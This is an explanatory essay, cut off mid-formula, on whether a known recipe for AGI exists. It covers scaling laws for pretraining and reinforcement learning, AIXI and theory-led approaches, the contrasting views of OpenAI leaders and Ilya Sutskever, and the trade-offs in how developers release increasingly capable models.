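# Is there a known recipe for AGI, and how cautiously should increasingly capable models be released?

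## What counts as a recipe for AGI, and why it matters for release

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it, and the people building it disagree about how. Some expect existing methods to suffice, given more data and more computing power ("compute"). Others think somebody still has to discover something important. They also disagree about how soon a company should release a new model, to whom, and in what form. People often argue that if nobody knows how to build AGI, nobody can foresee what the next model will be like, and that this should affect how developers release it. Whether this argument works depends a good deal on what counts as knowing how to build AGI.

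AGI is a loose term. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, it caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks, such as chess. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google (2025) defined it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, so a system that only matched people would meet Google's definition but not OpenAI's.

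The definition of AGI matters more now than it used to. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold. For anyone who agrees with Brockman, a recipe for AGI exists and has already worked, but for people with a more demanding definition, the claim that there is a recipe is still a forecast.

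### How developers make a model

In this debate, a recipe is a repeatable procedure that developers expect to produce a more capable model when they put in more resources. It covers the data, the architecture (the design of the network), the training method and the compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the current procedure as a series of stages.

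Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, a neural network, on this data. The network contains a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how strongly its parts influence one another. During pre-training, the network makes predictions about the data, such as the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce its errors. This happens over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network picks up whatever grammar or chemistry it has because doing so reduces its errors, and nobody writes either in by hand.

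Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Developers then train it further, and much of this later work is reinforcement learning: the model makes attempts, something scores them, and the algorithm strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The scores can come from human preferences between answers, or from automatic checks when a computer can verify the answer, as in mathematics or programming. Teams typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

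Developers also used reinforcement learning to make "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), dates the turning point at OpenAI to mid-2023, when early results from a project called RLSlow persuaded the company that it could scale this kind of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from later-stage training and from extra compute when models are used, and less from making models bigger.

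The recipe has changed while people were arguing about whether it was complete. People who think the recipe is known can count reasoning models as a refinement of it, while people who think an idea is missing can count them as an example of the kind of idea that was missing until 2023. Some of the dispute is about how to classify such changes, which no experiment will resolve.

### What a developer can choose at release

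Once a model exists, its maker has several options, and "release" is a rather coarse word for them.

The company can let only its own staff and software use the model, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders generally know little about this use. The company can also give access to selected partners, such as particular customers or outside testers. Or it can run the model as a hosted service, where people send requests to the company's servers through a chat page or a programming interface (an API). The company then keeps the weights and can monitor use, change the filters around the model or switch it off.

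Alternatively, the company can publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and its users can run it unmonitored and remove its safeguards more easily than they could with a hosted one. A hosted release is only partly reversible, because switching off the service prevents further use but does not undo what people have already done with it.

A developer can also combine these options in a staged release, widening access in steps, say from staff to partners to the public, and leaving time between steps to watch what happens.

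### Three questions inside one

"Is there a known recipe for AGI?" can mean any of the following.

1. Is there a procedure that will reach AGI if developers scale it up?
2. Is there a theory that explains why the procedure works?
3. Can anyone say beforehand what the next model will do?

People easily confuse these, usually by going from "nobody understands why this works" to "nobody knows whether it will go on working" or "nobody can tell what will come out". A baker with a reliable procedure but no theory of what yeast does to sugar can still make a good loaf every morning, and she can predict tomorrow's loaf very well because it will be the same as today's. If she tries a loaf ten times the size, the procedure may well still give bread, but her experience no longer tells her whether the crust will burn before the middle is done. Without a theory of how heat moves through dough, she will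 have to bake one and see. AI developers are nearly always in this second situation, working at a scale they have not tried before.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) compare neural networks to steam engines, which ran before thermodynamics existed and helped motivate it, and to aeroplanes, which people developed partly by trial and error before they had a full theory of flight. Practitioners found today's training methods for neural networks largely by trial and error, no unified framework explains why they work, and theory plays little part in everyday practice.

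A researcher can record every weight and every adjustment during training. Training is still unexplained because there are so many weights and adjustments, interacting in such complicated ways with data that nobody can characterise simply. Simon and colleagues are optimistic and think a theory is already taking shape, so the field may eventually be able to explain training.

It is easier to forecast the inputs to the procedure than whether it will reach AGI. In *From AGI to ASI*, a long Google DeepMind study of what might follow AGI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly growth rates: about 1.5 for hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware, and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold increase each year in "effective compute". They say the main uncertainty about scaling is how increases in scale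 will turn into capabilities. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to measurements, link a model's average error to its size, data or compute, but knowing the average error isn't enough to work out what the model can do.

Developers face two kinds of uncertainty about what their next model will do. Before training, they may not know which abilities a larger run will bring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. After training, they can test the model, but the same report finds that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. This second uncertainty is probably more important for a public release decision, because the company already has the finished model by then. The first bears more directly on whether to start the training run and on what staff may do with the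 model in its first weeks.

Pachocki gives different answers to the three questions without contradicting himself. He is confident in the procedure, and strongly expects, from OpenAI's internal results, that the present pace will last until recursive self-improvement, the point where AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Yet in the same essay, as the Chinese financial outlet 华尔街见闻's *RSI真的来了* reports, he calls large training runs experiments whose results often astonish the people running them. He adds that there is still no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how what a model learned in training carries over to new situations. The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026) quotes him describing such systems as "grown more than designed". His confidence in the procedure therefore does not imply that he can predict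 what the next model will be like.

### What starting from theory would look like

A theory can also exist without a workable recipe. The best-known example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) starts from the premise that unlimited compute would not by itself solve AI. It would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules of chess define the problem exactly, but it would not do so for driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems precisely. AIXI is a proposal for stating the general problem precisely.

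The set-up is a loop. The agent acts, the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward, and the cycle repeats. The agent's task is to collect as much total reward as it can. If it knew exactly how the environment worked, it could in principle compare every possible way of behaving and choose the best. It does not know, so Hutter has it consider every environment that a computer program could simulate, and give shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. In simplified form, the best policy at the outset is

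$$p^{*}=\arg\max_{p}\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V(p,q)$$

where $p$ is a policy (a complete rule for acting), $q$ is a program that simulates an environment, $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, and $V(p,q)$ is the total reward that the policy would collect there. As observations come in, the agent discards the programs that conflict with them and plans again with the rest. Under this weighting no other agent has a higher expected reward, although in a particular environment some other agent may do better.

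However, no computer can carry out the calculation. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) present AIXI as a proposed answer to how to solve AI with infinite computation, and state that it is incomputable. Hutter (2003) defines a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length $l$ and runs each for a time $t$. Its computation time grows as $t\cdot 2^{l}$. For programs of 1,000 bits, about the length of one sentence of plain text, $2^{l}$ is around $10^{301}$.

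That is most of the reason why AIXI did not produce today's systems. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter himself, write that practical algorithms which scale remain "elusive", and that Universal AI, the theory around AIXI, is not the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not explain how to build a combustion engine. In hindsight, they do see a connection. Predicting data well amounts to compressing it, so pre-training can be viewed as a rough, practical approximation of AIXI's ideal predictor, to which developers then add planning. They think this gives some support to the idea that current methods could make substantial progress toward AGI, but the arguments are "neither complete nor conclusive". Engineers built today's large pre-trained models largely without help from AIXI, which is older, though it may now help to explain why they work.

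Ben Goertzel tried another theory-led route, with less mathematics and more cognitive science. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2021) begins with a philosophical account of a mind as a set of patterns, formalises it, and works down through simplifying assumptions to a software design. A central idea is "cognitive synergy", in which separate processes, such as those for reasoning logically, learning programs and directing attention, share intermediate results and help one another when they get stuck. Goertzel's research programme led to a series of implemented systems: Webmind (1997–2001), Novamente (2001–2008), OpenCog (2008–2021) and then OpenCog Hyperon.

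These systems supported some narrow applications, and Goertzel says the AGI experiments with them aimed more at understanding the problem than at impressive results. He also writes that nobody has a theory that can guide the design of an AGI the way aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. Without one, even a theory-led programme has to find out by experiment which designs work. Mainstream AI researchers were also experimenting, but their methods turned out to improve with each increase in data and compute.

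I don't think this refutes the theory-led path. Goertzel observes that neural networks also had fairly useful formal theory for decades but produced little beyond toy examples until the supporting technology matured. His own approach could be at a similar stage. But neural networks succeeded mainly because the technology around them improved, and we still lack a better explanation of why they work.

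### From not foreseeing to releasing

Engineers do not have the kind of theory Goertzel describes. With one, they could calculate much of a model's behaviour before building it, and release would be a more ordinary engineering decision. How should a developer handle release if nobody can say with confidence what its next model will do?

On one reading, the developer should be more cautious, and should limit access to the model or withhold it until people understand it better. Tests cover the dangers that somebody thought of, so they may miss an unforeseen ability. If the model turns out to be dangerous, some of the harm may be permanent, and a developer that has released the weights openly cannot take them back.

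On the other reading, the same ignorance is a reason to release in small steps. If developers cannot predict from theory how a model will behave, they have to learn by observation, and laboratory tests reveal only part of what happens in use. A series of modest releases lets developers find unexpected problems while they are still small enough to correct, and gives everyone else time to adjust. If a developer holds back for a long time and then releases a much stronger model, those problems will appear all at once.

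The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for governments, the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. Neither reading follows from unpredictability alone. The cautious reading also requires that waiting brings understanding and that mistakes in release are hard to reverse. The step-by-step reading requires that small steps in capability bring only small surprises and that the lessons from one model hold for the next.

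## The view that the recipe is known

Several people who have run OpenAI think that pre-training followed by reinforcement learning, with more resources and steady refinement, is enough to reach AGI. They mean slightly different things by AGI, and most of them had a commercial interest when they spoke. But they have seen large training runs firsthand, and anyone can check their claims because they made them in public.

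### Altman, McGrew and Brockman

In *Reflections*, a January 2025 post on his personal blog, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company was now confident that "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time set this sentence beside OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. Altman's next sentence was about AI agents that might "join the workforce" that year, so he seems to have been thinking of jobs. He also admitted in the post that there is "still so much we don't know". Later that month, when rumours spread that OpenAI already had AGI, he told fans to lower their expectations (Fortune, 2025).

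Altman had a commercial reason to sound confident. He mentions in the same post that OpenAI had turned out to need a "crazy amount of capital", and investors are more likely to fund a company that knows how to use the money. He went further in December 2025, when he signed OpenAI's anniversary post, *Ten years* (2025), which says that in ten more years the company is "almost certain to build superintelligence", meaning AI well beyond human ability.

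Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, made a more specific claim in June 2025. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he predicted that people looking back from 2035 would name transformers (the network design behind today's language models), the scaling of pre-training, and reasoning, along with a growing ability to handle images and other media, and would find nothing else that was both new and fundamental. McGrew was less definite than the episode's title about where this leads: "maybe that's AGI, maybe it's something different". He added that he rather hoped he was wrong, since that would be more fun.

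As evidence, McGrew recalls that in 2020, just after GPT-3 finished training, the people in the room found the roadmap fairly obvious. They included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The plan was to scale up pre-training to get GPT-4, add other media until a model could operate a computer, and experiment with letting models use more compute when they answer. The companies then spent years roughly following that plan.

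A plan that holds up for five years is decent evidence of its makers' good judgment. But this account is one participant's hindsight, and it gives little attention to the hard part, which was learning whether the idea would scale. McGrew says OpenAI started developing reasoning in earnest in 2021, and Pachocki dates the results that convinced the company to mid-2023, so OpenAI had the right idea for about two years before it knew that it would. Sutskever, who was also there, now thinks an essential idea is still missing.

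McGrew had left OpenAI by the time of the interview, but the venture-capital firm hosting it had its own interest in the industry's prospects. Parts of his forecast were not especially good for AI companies. He expected progress in reasoning to slow once researchers had made the easy improvements, and he thought competition would push the price of AI agents down towards the cost of the compute they use.

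Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the boldest statement. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, Kantrowitz asked him why OpenAI had dropped Sora, its video-generation system, to concentrate on the GPT series. Brockman replied that there had been a debate about how far text models could go, but that "we have definitively answered that question" and they would go to AGI. The Decoder, a technology news site, called this a bold claim because researchers still disagree about whether a model trained mainly on text can learn to understand the world or whether that requires something more like Sora.

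By AGI, Brockman meant a system that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, even if it remains "jagged", far better than people at some things and oddly weak at others. He put OpenAI 70 to 80 per cent of the way there. When Kantrowitz asked whether the company might be missing something by concentrating on one line of models, he answered "absolutely, yes", and said that "you have to make a bet". That answer is hard to reconcile with calling the question "definitively answered". OpenAI also made the bet because it did not have enough compute for both lines, and Brockman was defending a choice the company had already made.

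In September 2026 he spoke again, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. The setting was highly commercial, as the interview came out with the launch of GPT-6 Astra. "We're into the AGI era now", he said, and either the previous model, Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". His test this time was whether a system behaves as people would expect of a real AI, for instance by learning from them and adapting to their needs. He regarded it as a detail whether the system is a transformer, or whether it stores memories in its weights or in written notes. Two years earlier, he said, people at OpenAI would have thought such systems needed to take in enormous amounts of text at once, but in practice a model that writes notes to itself had gone "unreasonably far". Meeting this looser standard would do little to settle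 whether the recipe can produce, for example, a system that runs a laboratory for a year without help.

At *AI Ascent*, a Sequoia event on 30 April 2026 whose transcript appeared as *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman said of OpenAI's business, "We buy, rent, build compute, and we resell it at a margin." A company in that business benefits if customers and investors believe that more compute reliably gives more capable models. They may be right, and much of the evidence is public and doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI.

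### The scaling law for pre-training

During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each position in a text. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions, so a lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95.

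In 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. One of their three methods was to fit a formula to the final losses:

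$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss at the end of pre-training, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. For example, several words could reasonably follow "she opened the". The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited training data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The fit gave $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

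The three-part shape has some basis in theory. Hoffmann and colleagues derive it by splitting the error into what no predictor could avoid, what a network of a given size cannot represent, and what limited training leaves unlearned. The exponents had to be measured by training models. Existing theory suggested one half for the size term in very simple two-layer networks, and one half as the best achievable rate for the data term, but both measured values were lower, and nobody had derived them beforehand.

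For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is $406.4/(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}\approx0.083$ and the data penalty is $410.7/(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}\approx0.163$. Adding $E$ gives a loss of about 1.937.

Training compute is roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so multiplying both $N$ and $D$ by 3.16, the square root of ten, increases compute tenfold. The model now has about 221 billion parameters and is trained on 4.4 trillion tokens. The size penalty falls to 0.056, the data penalty falls to 0.118, and the loss comes to about 1.865.

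So ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.072, or less than 4 per cent. The model's average uncertainty falls from the equivalent of about 6.9 equally likely tokens to about 6.5, and even an ideal predictor's would be about 5.4. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.051. McGrew described much the same pattern when he said that each increment in intelligence takes an exponential increase in compute.

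This is a poor return on the formula's own terms, but most of the 1.937 loss could never be removed. The tenfold increase removes 29 per cent of the 0.247 that better training could remove. The loss is also an average over all tokens, many of which are easy for any decent model, so a small fall may come mostly from the few that need real knowledge or several steps of reasoning. The formula has no term for any particular ability, so it cannot be used to tell whether a lower loss predicts one.

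### How the advice survived a faulty formula

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found a smooth relationship between a model's size and its loss. They concluded that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Developers followed this advice and trained very large models on fairly little text. OpenAI's GPT-3, for instance, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

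Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the weights. Developers normally lower it during training, which reduces the model's loss further. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run and took readings for short runs partway through it, before the learning rate had fully come down. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

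Hoffmann and colleagues then tested this directly by training a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data. Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests, and it beat Gopher by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. This was a real extrapolation, because the largest experiment in one of their methods used only about a two-hundredth of Chinchilla's compute. The result confirmed the advice about how to allocate compute, and it is probably the best published evidence from that period that developers could plan a large training run from small ones.

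The fitted formula was wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a figure in the Chinchilla paper by reading the position and colour of each dot, and fitted the formula again. They got $E=1.8172$, $A=482.01$, $B=2085.43$, $\alpha=0.3478$ and $\beta=0.3658$. The published constants had implied an optimum of around 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones implied about 20, the ratio Chinchilla had used.

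One cause was rounding, which matters when the exponent applies to a number in the trillions. The other was that the fitting software had stopped too early, because the original team had averaged the errors over data points instead of summing them. The team confirmed this. The early stop also explained some implausibly narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that justifying margins that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

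With the corrected constants, ten times the compute lowers the loss of the 70-billion-parameter example from 1.974 to 1.921. This fall of 0.053 is about a quarter smaller than with the original constants. The two versions of the curve agree closely where there are measurements, differing by only 2 per cent on Chinchilla's loss, but the loss that further training could remove is more than a third smaller in the corrected version.

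In the meantime, developers still had the right advice despite the formula's wrong constants, because Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached it by two other methods. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later work has reproduced the equal-scaling result and found it robust to sizeable perturbations. Researchers are still adjusting the equation, though. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different form whose error when extrapolating to larger models, on one large set of runs, is about a third as large as the original's.

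Developers no longer follow the 20-to-1 ratio closely. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects heavy use may spend extra on training to get one.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

The pre-training law does not cover reinforcement learning, and research on how that stage scales is much newer. In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues still described the methodology for scaling it as "more art than science" in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Companies were already spending rapidly growing amounts on reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, had used more than ten times as much compute on it for o3 as for o1.

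Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta or doing the work there, set out to find a usable law. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and held back 1,000 problems for testing. Each test point was a pass rate, the average share of the model's attempts that were correct. An S-shaped curve fitted these points better than the kind of formula used for pre-training:

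$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\cdot\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

$C$ is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, $R_C$ is the pass rate after spending it, and $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start. $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. ($A$ and $B$ are unrelated to the constants in the pre-training law.) If $B$ is 1, for example, spending three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ gives 75 per cent of the possible gain, and nine times gives 90 per cent.

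The project used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one hour on one AI chip). For the largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 100,000. The later measurements followed the extrapolation closely. The team also extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000 on a larger model, with a good match. If the recipe is known, part of a run should be enough to forecast the rest, as it was here.

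It worked only for stable recipes, however, and recipes differed in their ceilings. Some methods that led at small budgets fell behind at large ones. The software that generated the model's attempts and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities. Using higher numerical precision in the network's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the bigger improvements. Other techniques that people had expected to raise peak performance mostly changed how quickly a run approached its ceiling. The team's final recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods and contains no new principle, which fits fairly well with McGrew's view that the foundations are settled and the remaining work is hard refinement.

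The ceiling gives his side less support. The curve applies to one model and one set of training data. According to the curve, a recipe with a ceiling of 0.61 will never solve much more than 61 per cent of such problems, whatever the budget. To go higher, a developer has to change something, such as the method or the starting model, and Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model raised the ceiling substantially. So a complete recipe needs a supply of better starting models and better methods as well as more reinforcement learning.

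Developers also can't always tell where the ceiling is. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models pretraining and post-training together. The data did not pin down the ceiling within the compute available for its experiments, so the study fits only the middle of the S-curve, where multiplying compute by a given factor adds roughly the same amount each time. A run in that stretch looks as if it could keep improving indefinitely, because the straight part of the curve doesn't show how far away the bend is.

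Generality is a harder problem, since the recipe is supposed to produce a *general* intelligence. McGrew said that work on mathematics makes a model better at legal reasoning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that gains in mathematics carried over to other subjects less dependably. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Scaling curves also predicted later performance better for some training mixtures and subjects than for others.

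These were short runs on small models trained on a narrow range of tasks. The leading companies train on a far wider range, which may be how they get around the problem. In that case, their models' generality comes at least partly from covering many tasks, and somebody has to provide the tasks and a way to score them. Brockman told Kantrowitz that the field had become very good at training models on things it could measure, such as mathematics and programming, and that a good poem is much harder to grade. He expects AI graders working from written criteria to widen the range, though neither scaling law supports or contradicts that forecast. If he is right, the recipe will extend to a lot of work that has no answer key.

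Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new ways of solving problems or makes it favour ways it already had. On 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24 before training. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers followed a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. The original model may already have had some of those strategies but used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts.

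If training only reweights what pre-training put there, the recipe is limited by pre-training. Even so, reweighting can achieve a good deal. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, training raised the share of problems it could solve at least once in 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 per cent. The team also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can produce gains like this and curves of roughly the observed shape. This begins to explain the scaling curves, which engineers had started using a year earlier.

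### What "we know how" claims

Brockman acknowledges that the laws are not fully understood. At the Sequoia event, he called them "a deep and very beautiful mystery" and compared them to Newton's laws (*OpenAI's Greg Brockman*). "They're empirical", he said, and "we don't necessarily have all the theory to explain exactly why it works". He immediately added that capability keeps rising with compute and that "there's no wall".

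The two views are compatible, because a recipe can work even if no one has a theory of why. "There's no wall" is a fair summary of the measurements so far. Applying it to models a thousand times larger is an extrapolation, and the Chinchilla episode showed how widely two good fits can differ outside the range of the data.

The two equations give the average error in predicting text and the pass rate on a certain kind of problem, and neither includes AGI. The claim "we know how to build AGI" also assumes that lower error and higher pass rates will keep leading to broader competence until the result counts as AGI. A long and strong track record supports this assumption, since each generation of models trained this way has done things the previous one could not. It is reasonable to bet that this will continue, and Brockman himself used the word "bet".

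The optimists can fairly claim, then, to have a reliable procedure for making more capable models. OpenAI found it by experiment. Brockman told the podcast Cheeky Pint that to get results "you have to let reality hit you cold, hard in the face", find what is close to working, and put more effort into it. He describes new ideas as part of the procedure and expects more of them, but he doesn't expect to need one so different that today's methods would be the wrong place to start.

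Like Pachocki, Brockman trusts the procedure but is still surprised by its results. He told Stratechery that he had not foreseen that the public would love GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. OpenAI had been paying about 200 testers to use it. When staff tried Astra, they found that many of the instructions they had carefully written to show earlier models how to work made the new model perform worse.

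In the same interview, Brockman described a case where not understanding a model's work did no harm. OpenAI was using one of its models to optimise the design of a chip, with a month left before a deadline. The engineers could use the month to work out what the model had done or to get more optimisations. They chose more optimisations and read through the changes afterwards. Brockman said they could do this because they had built the design process so that they could verify the result. Engineers can write down what "correct" means for a chip and check it, but even people who know how to build a general-purpose model have no equivalent check for how it will behave with a billion users.

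## The view that an essential idea is still missing

According to McGrew, Ilya Sutskever was among the people who found the route to AGI fairly obvious in 2020. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which by November 2025 had raised $3 billion and was still doing only research. In an interview that month, he said he now expected the methods he had helped develop to "go some distance and then peter out". He thinks the kind of AI he wants to build would need something that nobody yet knows how to make.

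### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the field had an age of research from about 2012 to 2020, then an age of scaling until 2025. In the age of research, people tinkered and looked for interesting results. Then GPT-3 and the scaling laws showed that scaling up a particular mixture of data, compute and network size produced better models. He says companies loved this because it was a low-risk way to invest. Managers know roughly what they will get from buying more chips for pre-training, whereas researchers told to come up with something may produce nothing.

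Pre-training also spared developers from having to choose which skills to teach, because they wanted as much natural data as possible. But the data are finite, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Reinforcement learning can continue after that, but someone has to choose the tasks. Sutskever suspects that teams often choose tasks resembling the benchmarks they want the next model to do well on. That would help explain why models did so well on hard tests in 2025 while their economic effect lagged. He describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug while fixing the first, and when he points out the second, it brings back the first.

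Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

Sutskever thinks more scale would not fix this. Because compute was already so large by 2025, he doubts that a further hundredfold increase would transform everything, though he accepts that it would make a difference. He gave no measurement to support this, and the pre-training formula cannot settle the question because it predicts only average error. Seeing what models can do after such an increase will be better evidence. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a hundredfold increase would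 take a little over three years, until about 2029. Counting better algorithms as well shortens this to two years, but Sutskever could fairly reply that better algorithms come from research rather than scale.

Part of his idea for a better method is to use value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it ends. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it produces a solution. A grader then scores the solution, and the algorithm uses that one score to adjust every step, so the model learns nothing until the end. A chess player who loses a piece can tell that she has made a mistake before the game is over. Similarly, with a value function, a model that finds after a thousand steps that its approach to a proof is hopeless could learn immediately to avoid that approach.

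Sutskever thinks people have a very robust value function and emotions are part of it. He recalls reading about a man who lost all emotion through brain damage. The man stayed articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions.

Sutskever says the fundamental problem is that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". One sign is poor sample efficiency, meaning that models learn little from each example. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. Sutskever says value functions are not the missing idea, because anything a model can learn with one it can also learn without one, more slowly.

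One objection is that evolution did most of the teenager's training. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But evolution can hardly have prepared people for mathematics or programming, and they learn those from comparatively little practice too. He infers that people may have "better machine learning, period", in which case a machine could have it as well. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, because mathematics and programming may draw on older abilities that evolution did prepare, such as language and planning. He also allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which would make people harder to imitate.

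Sutskever says he has opinions about the principle behind human learning but cannot discuss them freely, so outsiders cannot judge whether he is close. Like Altman and Brockman, he also has a commercial interest, because SSI has much less money than OpenAI and so needs ideas to matter more than compute. He points out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he co-authored, was trained on two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. But he agreed when Patel objected that people had adopted the transformer only because it kept working at larger scales. Showing that an idea is the right one may therefore take more compute than finding it.

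Sutskever is also aiming for something other than AGI as usually defined. By that definition, he says, "a human being is not an AGI", because any one person lacks most human knowledge and learns on the job. He would like to build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, eager and rather ignorant, that could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. He expected this to take 5 to 20 years, so between 2030 and 2045. Because their targets differ, Brockman could be right about a system that does most work done on a computer, and Sutskever could also be right that nobody can yet build his 15-year-old.

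This target also changes what a developer can check before release. If a system does most of its learning in use, the developer can learn less from earlier tests about what it will be like once it has learned a job. Sutskever expects such a release to be gradual, with a period of trial and error, and he now puts more weight on showing AI to the public early.

### Other candidates for the missing idea

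Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, is the least committed of the doubters. In December 2025 he said on the lab's podcast that about half its effort went into scaling and half into new ideas, and that he expected AGI to need both. He has named gaps including continual learning (learning that continues after training ends) and long-term planning. With Google's resources, DeepMind can pursue both scaling and new ideas, whereas Brockman said OpenAI lacked the compute for two lines of models.

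Yann LeCun, who left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company, thinks models must learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts an abstract description of what will happen next. Such a system could predict that a dropped glass will break without predicting where every splinter will land, and could plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

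LeCun has also argued that models which write one token at a time must go astray in long answers. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer off course, then an answer of $n$ tokens stays on course with probability

$$(1-e)^{n}$$

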